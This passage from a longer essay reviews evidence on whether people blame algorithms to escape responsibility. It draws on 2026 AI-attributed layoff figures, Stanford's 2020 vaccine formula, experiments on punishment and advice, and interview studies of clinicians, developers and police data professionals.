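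This would make sense if people are comfortable using an algorithm as an excuse only when they also think it's good. Judge Hall, in Esthappan's study, both valued the risk scores and used them to justify decisions to victims. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and only 66 people chose the algorithm, so the groups were small. Participants also rated their confidence after making the choice, and someone who had just let an algorithm pick people for dismissal would have had a reason to say she trusted it.

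The experiment gave participants little blame to avoid. The engineers were imaginary, no one would ask about the decision, and a more accurate prediction improved the participant's chance of winning a gift voucher. Even participants who made their own predictions only supplied scores, which the company would compare with a threshold the participants didn't know. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, where an unfair choice could cost real money, the threat of punishment tripled the share of people who handed over the decision. Managers who have to dismiss colleagues they know are probably closer to that situation, so the weak result in Germany doesn't rule out that they would use an algorithm to avoid blame.

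### Companies that name AI when they cut jobs

Outside the laboratory, employers often mention AI when they dismiss people. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. It counted 75,321 announced cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 28% of these to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

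*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI from January to November 2026, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The 2025 figure must therefore have been about 55,000. Because employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall in 2026, AI's share rose from roughly 5% the year before.

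Most of these announcements probably don't displace responsibility onto AI. An executive who says "we're cutting 500 jobs because AI can now do the work" is giving AI as the reason for a decision that she presents as the company's own. If she said "the system selected these 500 people", she would be presenting her own decision as the algorithm's. The Challenger figures record statements of the first kind, whereas Maasland and Weißmüller studied decisions that might lead to the second. None of the reports on the 2026 job cuts quotes a manager saying that an AI system chose whom to dismiss.

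Naming AI as the reason for layoffs can still serve as an excuse. It suggests that technology left the company no choice, much as Bandura's subjects pleaded that circumstances had left them none. But the company could have kept everyone and produced more, moved people to other work, or let staff numbers fall as people left. An executive may also prefer to cite AI because investors will probably think better of a company that is automating than of one that hired too many people or is losing customers.

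On the other hand, employers who blame AI for job cuts may be telling the truth. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) says the labour data didn't support their explanations, but national data are a poor test of them. 142,393 jobs are such a small part of the US labour market that the unemployment rate, which was 4.1% in October 2026, could have stayed low even if all the explanations were true. 中财网 mentions research that found no mass unemployment from AI so far, but found that large companies adopting it cut a relatively high share of their staff, and that people early in their careers were affected most.

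Checking the claims company by company would be more useful. *Human Resources Director* reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-market analysts Lightcast said an employer's plan has to name the work that AI changes. Procter & Gamble comes fairly close. It plans to use automation to cut its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030, and outsiders will be able to see whether its factories and warehouses run with fewer people. Claims from a company that cites AI without naming any tasks are much harder to check.

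The monthly totals also depend on which employers happen to announce cuts. Employers attributed more than 16 times as many cuts to AI in November as in October, and AI systems can't have improved that much in a month. A few large employers with long-term plans could account for most of the jump. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that the companies citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology firms, and that they linked it to long-term plans for how work gets done. This suggests planning rather than a hurried excuse, although a company could also prepare an excuse in advance.

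A company could also name AI as both the reason for layoffs and the decision-maker. Suppose its executives tell a program to cut the payroll by a tenth while losing as little output as possible, and the program produces a list of 400 names. A manager can then truthfully tell each of the 400 that the system picked them. But the executives decided how much to cut and what to protect, and they could have told the program to spare people close to retirement or asked it for a shorter list.

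## Stanford's vaccine formula and whether blaming an algorithm works

The manager in that example would be telling the truth, but the 400 people losing their jobs might still reject the explanation. Stanford's hospital had its explanation rejected in December 2020, when its list for the first 5,000 doses of a Covid-19 vaccine included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents, who are qualified doctors still in training. Many residents were treating Covid patients, while some senior doctors on the list had worked from home since March.

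At least 100 residents and fellows protested at a photo session the hospital had arranged for the first injections on 18 December. Tim Morrison, the director of the ambulatory care team, told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). Leaders blamed the mistake on a "very complex" algorithm, as Joo recounts in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024).

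### Who wrote the rules

Stanford Medicine officials built the formula themselves after studying public guidelines, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. None of the news reports names the individuals who did it. The formula scored each employee from 0 to 3.48, and a higher score meant earlier vaccination. The score combined the employee's age, their job, and state health guidelines. People over 65 or under 25 got extra points. The job points depended on how common Covid was in the employee's role and department, and on how many of the hospital's Covid tests came from people in that role.

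Residents scored low on both age and job. A 29-year-old fell between the two favoured age groups. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) describes a chief resident's email saying that residents had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation because they rotate between units.

The number of doses mattered too. Pediatrics chair Mary Leonard wrote that the formula put most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses. Leaders hadn't realised that almost none of them would be in the first 5,000, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). The ranking may have looked acceptable until the hospital had to stop at 5,000.

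Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, told The Stanford Daily that other hospitals used similar variables and that the result depended on the weights. Younger staff move down the list if a hospital gives more weight to the risk of dying from Covid than to contact with Covid patients. Somebody has to choose between these aims before a formula can rank anyone. At UCSF, a medical centre in San Francisco, doctors, ethicists and equity experts met to make that choice and put everyone working in Covid units and emergency rooms, including the cleaners, in one priority group.

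The formula wasn't very complex. Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that it was essentially a set of rules turned into numbers, and that some researchers doubted whether it counted as an algorithm. The formula didn't learn from data. The AI Incident Database files the case under machine learning, although its own description calls the formula rules-based.

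### Who could have changed the list

On Thursday 17 December, the chief residents wrote to the hospital's leaders that they understood leaders had identified the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the list. Sehgal declined to comment on this. He said the mistake was that the first lists, meant for review, "became published and interpreted as final", and that the hospital began correcting them on Thursday morning.

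In both accounts, people could have changed the list before anyone was vaccinated. If the residents were right, leaders knew about the problem and left it, and if Sehgal was right, the hospital planned a human review but didn't complete it. The leaders' apology on Friday somewhat supports the residents, because the leaders admitted that they "should have acted more swiftly to address the errors", according to Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020).

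The response leaves little doubt that they had control. Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, asked the people on its list to bring a resident to take the vaccine in their place. The hospital dropped the formula and asked department heads who was at highest risk. By Monday night it had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows.

Stanford could also have found the problem earlier. In *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, Ross and Brodwin (2020) report a simple test suggested by Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist. The hospital could have emailed staff a copy of the tool, asked them to enter their job, age and level of training, and checked who ranked highest.

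Stanford is therefore one of the few cases with good evidence both that leaders blamed an algorithm and that they could have overruled it. But the evidence concerns the hospital as an institution more than any one person. The reports don't show that Morrison, who faced the crowd, wrote the rules or saw the list in time to change it.

Blame avoidance is a plausible explanation, because the leaders' account changed after the first one failed. On Thursday the chief residents were already complaining that leaders were "pointing to an error in an algorithm". After Friday's protest and the news coverage, the leaders wrote to staff, "We take complete responsibility". But they may have been sincere both times, since someone can honestly believe that the formula went wrong without thinking much about who wrote it. The formula was flawed, and Morrison called it "our" algorithm. According to Ross and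 Brodwin, administrators who first blamed the algorithm also said that humans had to answer for its mistake.

### How the residents responded

One protester answered Morrison by shouting "Algorithms suck!" Joo sees the protesters' language as part of a tendency to treat software as if it were human. Joo may be right, but the protesters could also have been expressing contempt for the excuse, and the residents' written statements support that reading. A neurology resident wrote to NPR that people make algorithms, that people had reviewed these results several times, and that those who approved the decision were responsible. The chief residents wrote that humans have a responsibility to oversee such algorithms.

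The residents were a difficult audience for this excuse because they knew which senior doctors were working from home and believed that the leaders had known about the error for days. A stranger who reads about the case in a newspaper knows less and might be more forgiving. We also can't know how angry the residents would have been if the leaders had never mentioned the algorithm, but experiments can make that kind of comparison.

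### Punishment after a machine's mistake

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people punish someone less for a bad result if a machine produced it. The experiment involved 149 people at a German university in 2019. Each participant spent up to five minutes on ten visual logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would count toward another participant's pay. For one group the delegate was another person, and for the other it was an algorithm the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer drew one of the ten answers at random, and the other participant got extra money if it was correct.

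Everyone also judged the person whose choice affected their own pay. They could raise or cut that person's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They didn't yet know what the person had done, so they entered an amount for each possible case. The average amounts were as follows:

| Delegate available | Result | Person used own answers | Person delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Success | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 |
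| Machine | Success | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 |
| Human | Failure | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Machine | Failure | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. All the averages are positive, so the typical participant gave a smaller reward for failure and didn't take money away. The researchers tested each row separately, and a significant result in one row and a non-significant result in another don't show that the two rows differ. People who delegated to the machine also earned 3.22 units more after a success, when they had no blame to avoid. If participants liked the choice of a machine, that preference could also explain most of the 4.43 extra units after a failure.

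The participants who delegated had also really handed over the task. They hadn't written the algorithm, couldn't check its answers and gained nothing from a mistake. Stanford's leaders wrote the formula and could look at the list, so the study's result, even if correct, may not apply to them.

### Does blaming the AI help the company?

People can blame a machine more without blaming the humans involved any less. Joo ran three studies on whether people blame an AI system more if they think it has a mind, and whether they then blame others less. In the first, 180 people read about cases based on real incidents, including one modelled on Stanford's vaccine formula, and divided 100% of the responsibility among those involved. On average, they gave the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. Participants who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share and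 the company a smaller one.

The second study varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants read that a university had used an AI program to decide the order in which to vaccinate its medical workers. Others read the same story about "Tay", a tall 30-year-old male AI who liked coffee, had a dog and loved Star Wars. Participants rated each party's fault separately on a scale from 1 to 7. Tay got more blame than the nameless program (3.03 against 2.36), but this didn't reduce the blame given to the programmers and the company. Their ratings were slightly higher in Tay's case, though the difference could be due to chance.

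In the third study, 101 participants again had to divide 100% of the blame, this time for an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. Giving the AI a name and a personality raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%. But with a fixed total, any blame the AI gains must come from someone else. The drop in the company's share was also only just significant in a one-sided test. Joo advises caution because the company's blame fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total.

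*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total, who could blame everyone as much as they liked. In one study's scenario, a woman called Taylor goes to a hospital emergency room with heart attack symptoms. The hospital's AI system classifies her as non-critical, and she waits eight hours. Depending on the version, she then either gets medication or dies.

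Participants blamed both the hospital and the system's developer heavily. The patient's death mainly increased blame for the hospital, while a discriminatory reason for the AI's decision, such as Taylor's sex, mainly increased blame for the developer. Whether the AI gave an ordinary explanation did not affect how much participants blamed any of them.

Participants disagreed most about how much to blame the AI. Some wrote that software can't deserve blame, and gave it almost none. Others wrote that the AI had made the decision, and blamed it about as much as they blamed the people. This second group still blamed the hospital as much as other participants did, and the developer slightly more.

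This result suggests that blaming an algorithm is unlikely to work as an excuse. Stanford was both the developer and the hospital, and its points formula was even less like a mind than Tay was. Calling the formula "very complex" may have made it sound more independent than it was, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Officials who take an algorithm's advice

Judges and managers who use an algorithm usually treat its output as advice and make the decision themselves. An MIT study, *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), examined how people judge such decision-makers when the outcome suggests racial bias, using scenarios from courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human less responsible if an AI system had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. But advice from another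 human reduced the decision-maker's perceived responsibility by about the same amount. The published summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it's hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, found no reduction in blame. They tested a common worry among legal scholars, that judges will follow algorithms because they can blame the algorithms for mistakes. Their respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both recommend either probation or prison, so the judge either follows or rejects the advice.

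The first experiment had 2,765 respondents in two samples representative of the US population. Respondents blamed a judge who received the algorithm's advice more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale if the judge followed the advice and about 6% if the judge rejected it. The source of the advice made no significant difference. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge less as a result.

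These effects were small and no longer significant in a second experiment with 1,423 people. Ozer and colleagues therefore don't claim that following an algorithm makes things worse for a judge, but their results are strong evidence that it doesn't give much protection. The advice also had no effect on whether respondents would vote for the judge.

The second experiment suggests why. Respondents assigned more blame to a judge who agreed with the algorithm if they thought the judge should have relied more on their own judgment. One commented that judges "hold the office". The public may see following a score as a failure to do the job, much as some of the Pennsylvania judges did. This explanation is tentative because the researchers measured the opinion after respondents had read about the death, and people who already blamed the judge may have looked for a reason.

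When the judge had overruled the algorithm, respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. Most respondents weren't so trusting, which may be why average blame hardly changed.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), a newer experiment, studied selfish choices, where the decision-maker does harm deliberately. It compared people who had followed selfish advice from a human with people who had followed it from an AI. Participants punished the decision-maker no differently in the two cases. They placed slightly more responsibility on a human adviser than on an AI one (37.8 against 35.7, where a higher score means more responsibility for the adviser), so if anything, blaming a colleague would shift more responsibility than blaming an AI.

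### Why the results differ

| Study | Who was judged | What the machine did | Effect on that person or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Someone who handed over a puzzle | Solved the puzzle | Slightly better treatment after a failure |
| Joo | A company | Made the decision | Less blame for a humanlike AI, but only out of a fixed total |
| Lima and colleagues | A hospital and a developer | Made the decision | Heavy blame, even from people who blamed the AI |
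| *The Algorithm Let Them Do It* | A decision-maker who seemed biased | Gave advice | Less responsibility, as with a human adviser |
| Ozer and colleagues | A judge | Gave advice | No less blame |
| *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment* | Someone who acted selfishly | Gave advice | Same punishment as with a human adviser |

Observers may mainly blame whoever takes the harmful step, which would explain much of the pattern. Experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) support this. In one scenario, an AI tells a human to make money, and the human independently decides to hack banks. In another, the human gives the instruction and the AI decides to hack. In both cases, participants blamed the hacker more and thought the hacker had done more to cause the harm and was better able to foresee it.

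A judge who follows a score still takes the harmful step by signing the order, while someone who hands over a puzzle doesn't personally give the wrong answer. Delegating with a vague goal may therefore be a better excuse than taking advice. A landlord who tells his software to maximise revenue might get less blame for a cruel rent increase than one who reads the software's suggestion and sends the letter himself, although both chose to use it.

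Intention probably matters as well. The participants who delegated puzzles had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, so a failure was just bad luck. Someone who takes selfish advice keeps the money, whoever suggested it. The MIT result is harder to explain this way, because its decision-makers also made the final choice and still escaped some blame. Perhaps participants thought that the bias came from the algorithm's data and that the human passed it on without noticing. They would be less likely to think this about a drunk driver's crash, because the harm the judge was supposed to prevent is obvious.

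Observers also expect different things from people in different positions. People elect or appoint judges to use their own judgment, but nobody expects a student in a laboratory to solve every puzzle personally.

If observers blame whoever acts last, they may also blame someone who had little real choice, which is the danger of the moral crumple zone. Lima and colleagues cite research on car crashes in which people held the user more responsible when the car was partly autonomous and the developer more responsible when it was fully autonomous. A driver supervising a nearly automatic car could therefore get most of the blame for a fault that came too quickly to correct. But Feier and colleagues cite studies in which people who monitored an AI system got less blame than people who worked without one. Taylor's case doesn't resolve this conflict, because the hospital chose to use the system and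 left her waiting for eight hours, so its heavy share of the blame seems fair.

### An excuse that may persuade only the speaker

No decision-maker in these experiments blamed the algorithm. The judge in the drunk-driving story never says the algorithm decided, and Taylor's hospital issues no statement. Participants learned of the machine's role from a neutral description. Hearing about it from the person under suspicion could make things worse, as it seems to have done at Stanford, or draw attention to a machine people would otherwise have ignored.

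People may also be poor at predicting how an audience will react. Feier and colleagues found that 56% of participants delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so participants don't seem to have expected the milder treatment. Kentucky's judges may have made the opposite mistake. If they granted lenient bail because they expected to share the blame with the legislature, they expected more sympathy than Ozer and colleagues' respondents gave. But a judge may worry less about the average voter than about one newspaper or one election opponent, and we can learn little about either from surveys of the public.

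Joo cites research by Dong and Bocian that may explain why people keep blaming algorithms even though the excuse often fails. They found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. A Stanford official could therefore have found the algorithm a convincing explanation and been surprised that the residents didn't.

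## What doctors and system builders say about their own responsibility

Most doctors interviewed say that the responsibility is theirs, although Dong and Bocian's result suggests that professionals would blame AI for their own mistakes.

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The interviews took place over Zoom between March and June 2026 and lasted 38 minutes on average. All 17 used AI, eight of them daily, most often to ask a large language model such as ChatGPT for diagnoses they might have missed.

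### Formal and felt responsibility

Fourteen trainees said that the doctor makes the decision, and 11 said that responsibility cannot pass from the doctor to the AI. They didn't accept "The LLM said so" as a justification for how a doctor treats a patient. But they also described relief, because the model's "outside perspective" made decisions feel easier. Seven worried that AI could make doctors feel less responsible or lead them to hand decisions over to it.

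All seven trainees who raised this worry also said that either the decision or the responsibility remains with the doctor, according to Dreher and colleagues' list of which trainee made which point.

They could say both without contradiction because formal and felt responsibility are different. Formal responsibility means having to answer to the patient or a court, and it doesn't change when a doctor uses a chatbot. Felt responsibility is the doctor's own sense that the decision is hers, and it can weaken when somebody else seems to have looked at the case. One trainee said that in a hospital "you just call the senior physician", whereas a general practitioner is alone and so more inclined to ask AI. A senior physician who confirms a diagnosis takes on some responsibility for it, so the junior doctor's relief is partly justified, but ChatGPT can give the same reassurance without taking on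 any responsibility. Another trainee said that responsibility could be truly shared only if a manufacturer accepted legal liability for the answers.

Some of the relief may come from feeling less uncertain rather than less responsible. Eleven trainees said that AI reduced their uncertainty. Like the Wisconsin officials who used COMPAS, a doctor who has checked a diagnosis against a second source has some reason to feel better about it. Nine trainees also warned of false security. One said that a matching suggestion from the AI removes some uncertainty, "but with such an aftertaste".

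The trainee who spoke of feeling less responsible was describing what could happen to doctors, not reporting a personal experience. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these doctors recognise the danger, but weaker evidence that they have felt less responsible themselves. The military cadets in Salatino and colleagues' experiment did report feeling less responsible for their own decisions.

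Doctors elsewhere also tend to accept formal responsibility. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), an interview study of cancer care, one participant said of a wrong interpretation that "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI". In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), a British study, a doctor who signs the treatment orders was less sure, and asked how much of the blame for wrong advice should fall on the developers.

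### What the developers say

Developers choose a system's data, method and thresholds, often long before anyone applies it to a case, and they rarely meet the people it affects. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 developers in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. The developers' projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

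Many of these practitioners assigned responsibility to someone more powerful. One said that an organisation using data first asks "is this legal?", while ethics is "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Another relied on their employer's ethical motto but couldn't remember what its letters stood for. A third advised clients on what to consider but said "ultimately, it's up to the client".

Others placed responsibility with the people who use the product. One compared supplying technology to making guns for an army, saying "you just did your job and you made the tool." Orr and Davis also report that practitioners held the machines themselves partly responsible, because they learn and change in ways nobody can foresee. The evidence for this is thinner. In one example, a practitioner imagines that a medical system has killed someone and says that the developers missed the fault "not because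 we were negligent, but just because it is so complicated", which presents the death as an honest accident and doesn't blame the machine.

The practitioners kept some responsibility for themselves because their clients didn't understand the technology. One said there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". How the work is done can matter a great deal. Another said they settled for a modest improvement to a system because they had only an afternoon to spend on it.

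Both client and developer can use this division of labour as an excuse. One practitioner described executives who ask for maximum profit and data scientists who take this to mean maximum clicks, until the company's advertisements appear on a neo-Nazi website that nobody wanted to support. The executive resembles the participants in Köbis and colleagues' study who turned the dial to profit, except that she instructs a person instead of a machine. She can truthfully say that she never asked for those advertisements, and the data scientist can truthfully say that the instruction was to maximise profit, although either person could have ruled out such websites.

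### Four arguments from the Dutch police

Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, interviewed 21 people who build data systems in the Dutch police, each for about an hour, and observed four online meetings of the force's data science community. They focused on how these professionals decide that a system is good enough to try out or put into use.

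The data professionals had a lot of control over this. Managers often gave them no clear goal and agreed to whatever they proposed. Twelve conceded there was usually no agreed standard for things like accuracy. One described a dashboard that had to turn green before his team could launch an application. When the interviewer asked how the team had decided what counted as green, he said such standards are things "data scientists just kinda make up". None of the 21 recalled checking their reading of the rules with the force's privacy officers or lawyers before building it into a system.

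They knew that they had this freedom, and they cared about privacy and fairness. But they also gave four kinds of reason why their responsibility was limited:

- Their work doesn't affect citizens directly (10 of the 21).
- Managers, colleagues who review the code and the eventual users all share the decisions, and somebody will catch a mistake (about 85%).
- The system is still an experiment, and everyone has been told that it may make mistakes (12 of the 21).
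- It is too early to think about values, or there is no time to do so now.

The argument about shared decisions is a clear example of what Bandura called diffusion of responsibility. It is also partly correct, because none of the systems the Dutch police used made decisions without a human. But someone later in the process is a safeguard only if she checks what she receives. Waardenburg and colleagues watched a Dutch police commander settle doubts about a slide by trusting the department that made it.

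The man with the dashboard also gave the argument about citizens. "No one gets shot because I put something at the top of a list", he said, and then corrected himself, "But yeah, actually it does happen that way." He is one of the few people in this literature who describe both their control and their reasons for feeling less responsible. He doesn't seem to have been avoiding blame, since he volunteered the weakness in his argument. He may have believed the argument until he said it aloud, or he may have found it comfortable and never examined it.

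Fest and colleagues interpret this distancing as unease about a new role. Most of the data professionals had been in their jobs for less than two years, few had experience of ordinary police work, and the force had not settled who was responsible for what. Their interpretation seems fair, but it doesn't explain why the data professionals didn't regularly use the available guidance. Nearly all of them knew of the police's own quality framework for big data, which lists the relevant values.

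### Leaving the decision to the user

Managers who commission a system can distance themselves too. *Disengagement through Algorithms* (Poiroux, 2024) draws on 40 interviews with managers, engineers and expert users in six European projects. Poiroux suggests that the people who started these projects wanted to stop prescribing decisions themselves, which left the users to choose. They didn't want to automate decisions or replace anyone. They seem to have given up control along with the responsibility, whereas ICE headquarters removed the release option and its spokesman then said that officers made the decisions.

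These projects judged their algorithms mainly by whether users found them useful and easy to interpret. Similarly, of the 18 Dutch data professionals who discussed the matter with Fest and colleagues, 15 called user satisfaction the most important test of their work. But a detective can be satisfied with a tool that treats suspects unfairly. If builders leave fairness to users and ask them only whether the tool is helpful, perhaps nobody considers fairness.

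Responsibility can therefore move in several directions, and in each case the speaker keeps some control:

| Where the speaker places responsibility | Example | What the speaker still controls |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Some of Orr and Davis's practitioners, who say that AI systems change unpredictably | Design and testing |
| The law, the employer or the client | Practitioners who ask only whether a system is legal, or leave ethics to the client | How to carry out the instruction |
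| Colleagues | Dutch data professionals who expect others to catch mistakes | The standard for "good enough" |
| The user | The practitioner who compared the work to making guns | Whether to build the tool, and what it can do |
| Oneself | German trainees | Whether to follow the AI's suggestion |

In *Bridging perspectives* (2026), most health professionals accepted final responsibility for clinical decisions, and most AI experts assigned it to them. The experts weren't necessarily making excuses, since they were describing the regulations. Some added that responsibility may return to developers who don't make clear which cases their system is for.

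Doctors can accept responsibility for decisions made with AI and still think this unfair. Physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) said that they are ultimately responsible but don't control how the systems work. One wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought this unlikely. A health care provider in the focus group study *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave an example where responsibility should be shared. A hospital introduces a model and forgets about it, the model breaks six months later, and clinicians prescribe the wrong thing. A doctor who blames the hospital for not monitoring the model isn't displacing her own responsibility, because monitoring was never her job.

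### Experts who hide the AI and experts who display it

Professionals may describe a decision differently to an interviewer and to a client, so it helps to watch them with clients. For *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) did this at three companies where managers had given the experts' decisions to an AI tool. The experts could not easily overrule the tool, but they still had to explain its decisions.

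At a large German bank, a tool approved or rejected loans and gave the loan consultant a one-page list of reasons for each rejection. Consultants hid the page from customers, for instance by not turning the screen towards them, and gave their own reasons instead. One recommended mentioning a new income threshold, because "How should the customer know?" In a meeting the researchers observed, a consultant blamed a rejection on the customer's credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about.

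These consultants did the reverse of the housing caseworker and explained the system's decision as if it rested on their own expertise. Telling customers "the system decided" would have been close to the truth, but the consultants were afraid that customers would then see no reason to visit them.

Recruiters at a global consumer goods company chose job candidates for senior managers, who had often dismissed their choices. When an AI tool began to select the candidates, the recruiters put its personality scores in their presentations, and one described showing the scores without adding any personal judgment. The managers were impressed at first, but soon asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad.

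The recruiters then spent four months redesigning the tool's report with its developers. One recruiter's dream was to "let the tool speak for itself". The recruiters wrote a description for each personality score, chose which groups of employees the report would compare candidates with, and had it suggest interview questions. These choices influenced how managers saw the candidates, but looked to them like neutral output from the AI.

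This is good evidence of people using their control and crediting the tool with the result, because it comes from about 180 days of observation as well as interviews. The recruiters had little control over which candidates the tool selected, so they were misleading only about the report. They seem to have mainly wanted managers to listen to them. They may also have wanted to avoid blame, since managers had complained that weak candidates were wasting their time, and the recruiters' appraisals depended on how many candidates passed the interview.

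Mayer and colleagues conclude that experts hide the AI when clients respect their expertise and display it when clients don't. Experts who sorted seeds at a plant-breeding company also hid the AI at first. But their clients, with whom they were in constant contact, kept asking for better explanations, so the experts studied the machine's images until they could provide them. The bank's consultants, whose customers rarely came back, never changed their approach. Three workplaces are too few to establish this rule, but it would also fit Pennsylvania's judges.

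### "Agentic loafing"

In *Agentic Loafing*, Issa, Petani and Glavas (2026) define the title term as clinicians' intentional but unexamined delegation of decisions to AI. In their account, clinicians delegate because they can blame the algorithm if the patient does badly and take the credit if the patient does well, which the paper calls "credible disavowal". The paper calls the resulting lack of accountability for failures "risk evaporation".

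These claims rest on 11 podcast episodes and eight white papers and similar reports. Issa and colleagues didn't interview or observe any clinicians. Most of the podcast guests were professors, executives or consultants, though some were doctors. They discussed what might happen. One asked listeners to imagine a "worst-case scenario" in which a patient asks the reason for a diagnosis and the doctor answers that the model says so. Others asked who would be responsible if AI caused harm. None of the passages quoted in the paper describes a real clinician blaming an algorithm.

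Some of the paper's own material contradicts it by suggesting that responsibility would fall on the doctor, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, rather than disappear. It quotes a McKinsey report saying that healthcare lawyers were clear that accountability ultimately rests with the clinician. A white paper from the MPS Foundation warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who absorb the blame for developers' choices.

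Issa and colleagues also propose a score from 0 to 5 for how much agentic loafing occurs in a clinical unit. It is the average of three measures: how quickly clinicians approve the AI's recommendations, how few decisions have a named person responsible for them, and how much more often clinicians accept recommendations that the AI is confident about. In one invented example, the calculation is

(4.5 + 1.5 + 4.0) / 3 ≈ 3.3

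which counts as moderately high. The 1.5 is odd, because it describes a unit where only 30% to 40% of decisions have a named person responsible, which should mean a high risk on that measure. The confidence measure is doubtful too. If the AI is right more often when it is confident, a careful doctor should accept more of its confident recommendations. The authors call the tool preliminary, and they have tried it only on invented cases.

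Some doctors may well engage in agentic loafing, letting an AI decide and feeling less responsible for the result. The experiments on delegation make this plausible, but Issa and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis.

### Surveys

Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, surveyed 287 people in Romania between April 2025 and April 2026, including dentists, lawyers, forensic doctors, healthcare administrators and patient representatives. Asked who is responsible for malpractice involving AI, 77.4% chose the treating clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution. Answers to surveys like this depend heavily on the options offered.

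These figures add up to 155% because people could choose several answers. As in the hotel experiment, someone who holds the developer responsible may still hold the clinician fully responsible. The percentages also combine the answers of dentists, who were judging their own profession, with those of lawyers and patient representatives.

In *Preparing future dentists for artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey in China, most respondents said that developers, doctors and medical organisations share responsibility for AI-related errors. Respondents who gave that answer could expect to carry nearly all of the responsibility as dentists, or hardly any. Doctoral students were more likely than others to choose the developers, perhaps because they knew more about how research data can go wrong.

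Both surveys were about who is responsible for AI errors in general. To detect displacement, researchers would have to ask professionals how responsible they felt for a particular decision they had made with AI and for a similar one they had made alone, then compare the answers.

### Checking what people say

In Dreher and colleagues' interviews, 11 of 17 general practice trainees said responsibility stays with the doctor. This shows what the profession expects more clearly than how the trainees feel, because a doctor who told a researcher that the chatbot was responsible for a patient's treatment would sound unfit to practise. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that the trainees may have given socially desirable answers, and the trainees may have wanted the good opinion of the interviewer, who was a general practice trainee too. Three trainees acknowledged cases in which an AI's answer had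 threatened to influence them strongly, and these admissions deserve more weight because they were awkward to make.

The system builders were probably less guarded. They seem to have regarded "it's up to the client" and "it's still an experiment" as ordinary facts about their work, which suggests they believed them. But builders who agree to an interview about ethics may think about the subject more than their colleagues do, and Orr and Davis found that many builders were reluctant to give details of their systems.

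Observation can reveal what people leave out of interviews. A loan consultant could truthfully tell an interviewer "I explain the decision to the customer" without mentioning the page of reasons hidden on the screen. But observation can't show how responsible the consultant feels, so researchers need both methods.

Issa and colleagues suggest keeping a log of the AI's recommendation, the clinician's final decision and the clinician's name. If the log also included the doctor's opinion before she consulted the AI, researchers could see how often she changed her mind and compare this with her own account. The German trainees mostly use free applications on their own devices, outside their practices' systems. One of them said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it", but the practice probably has no record that could confirm this.

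## How courts decide who made an automated decision

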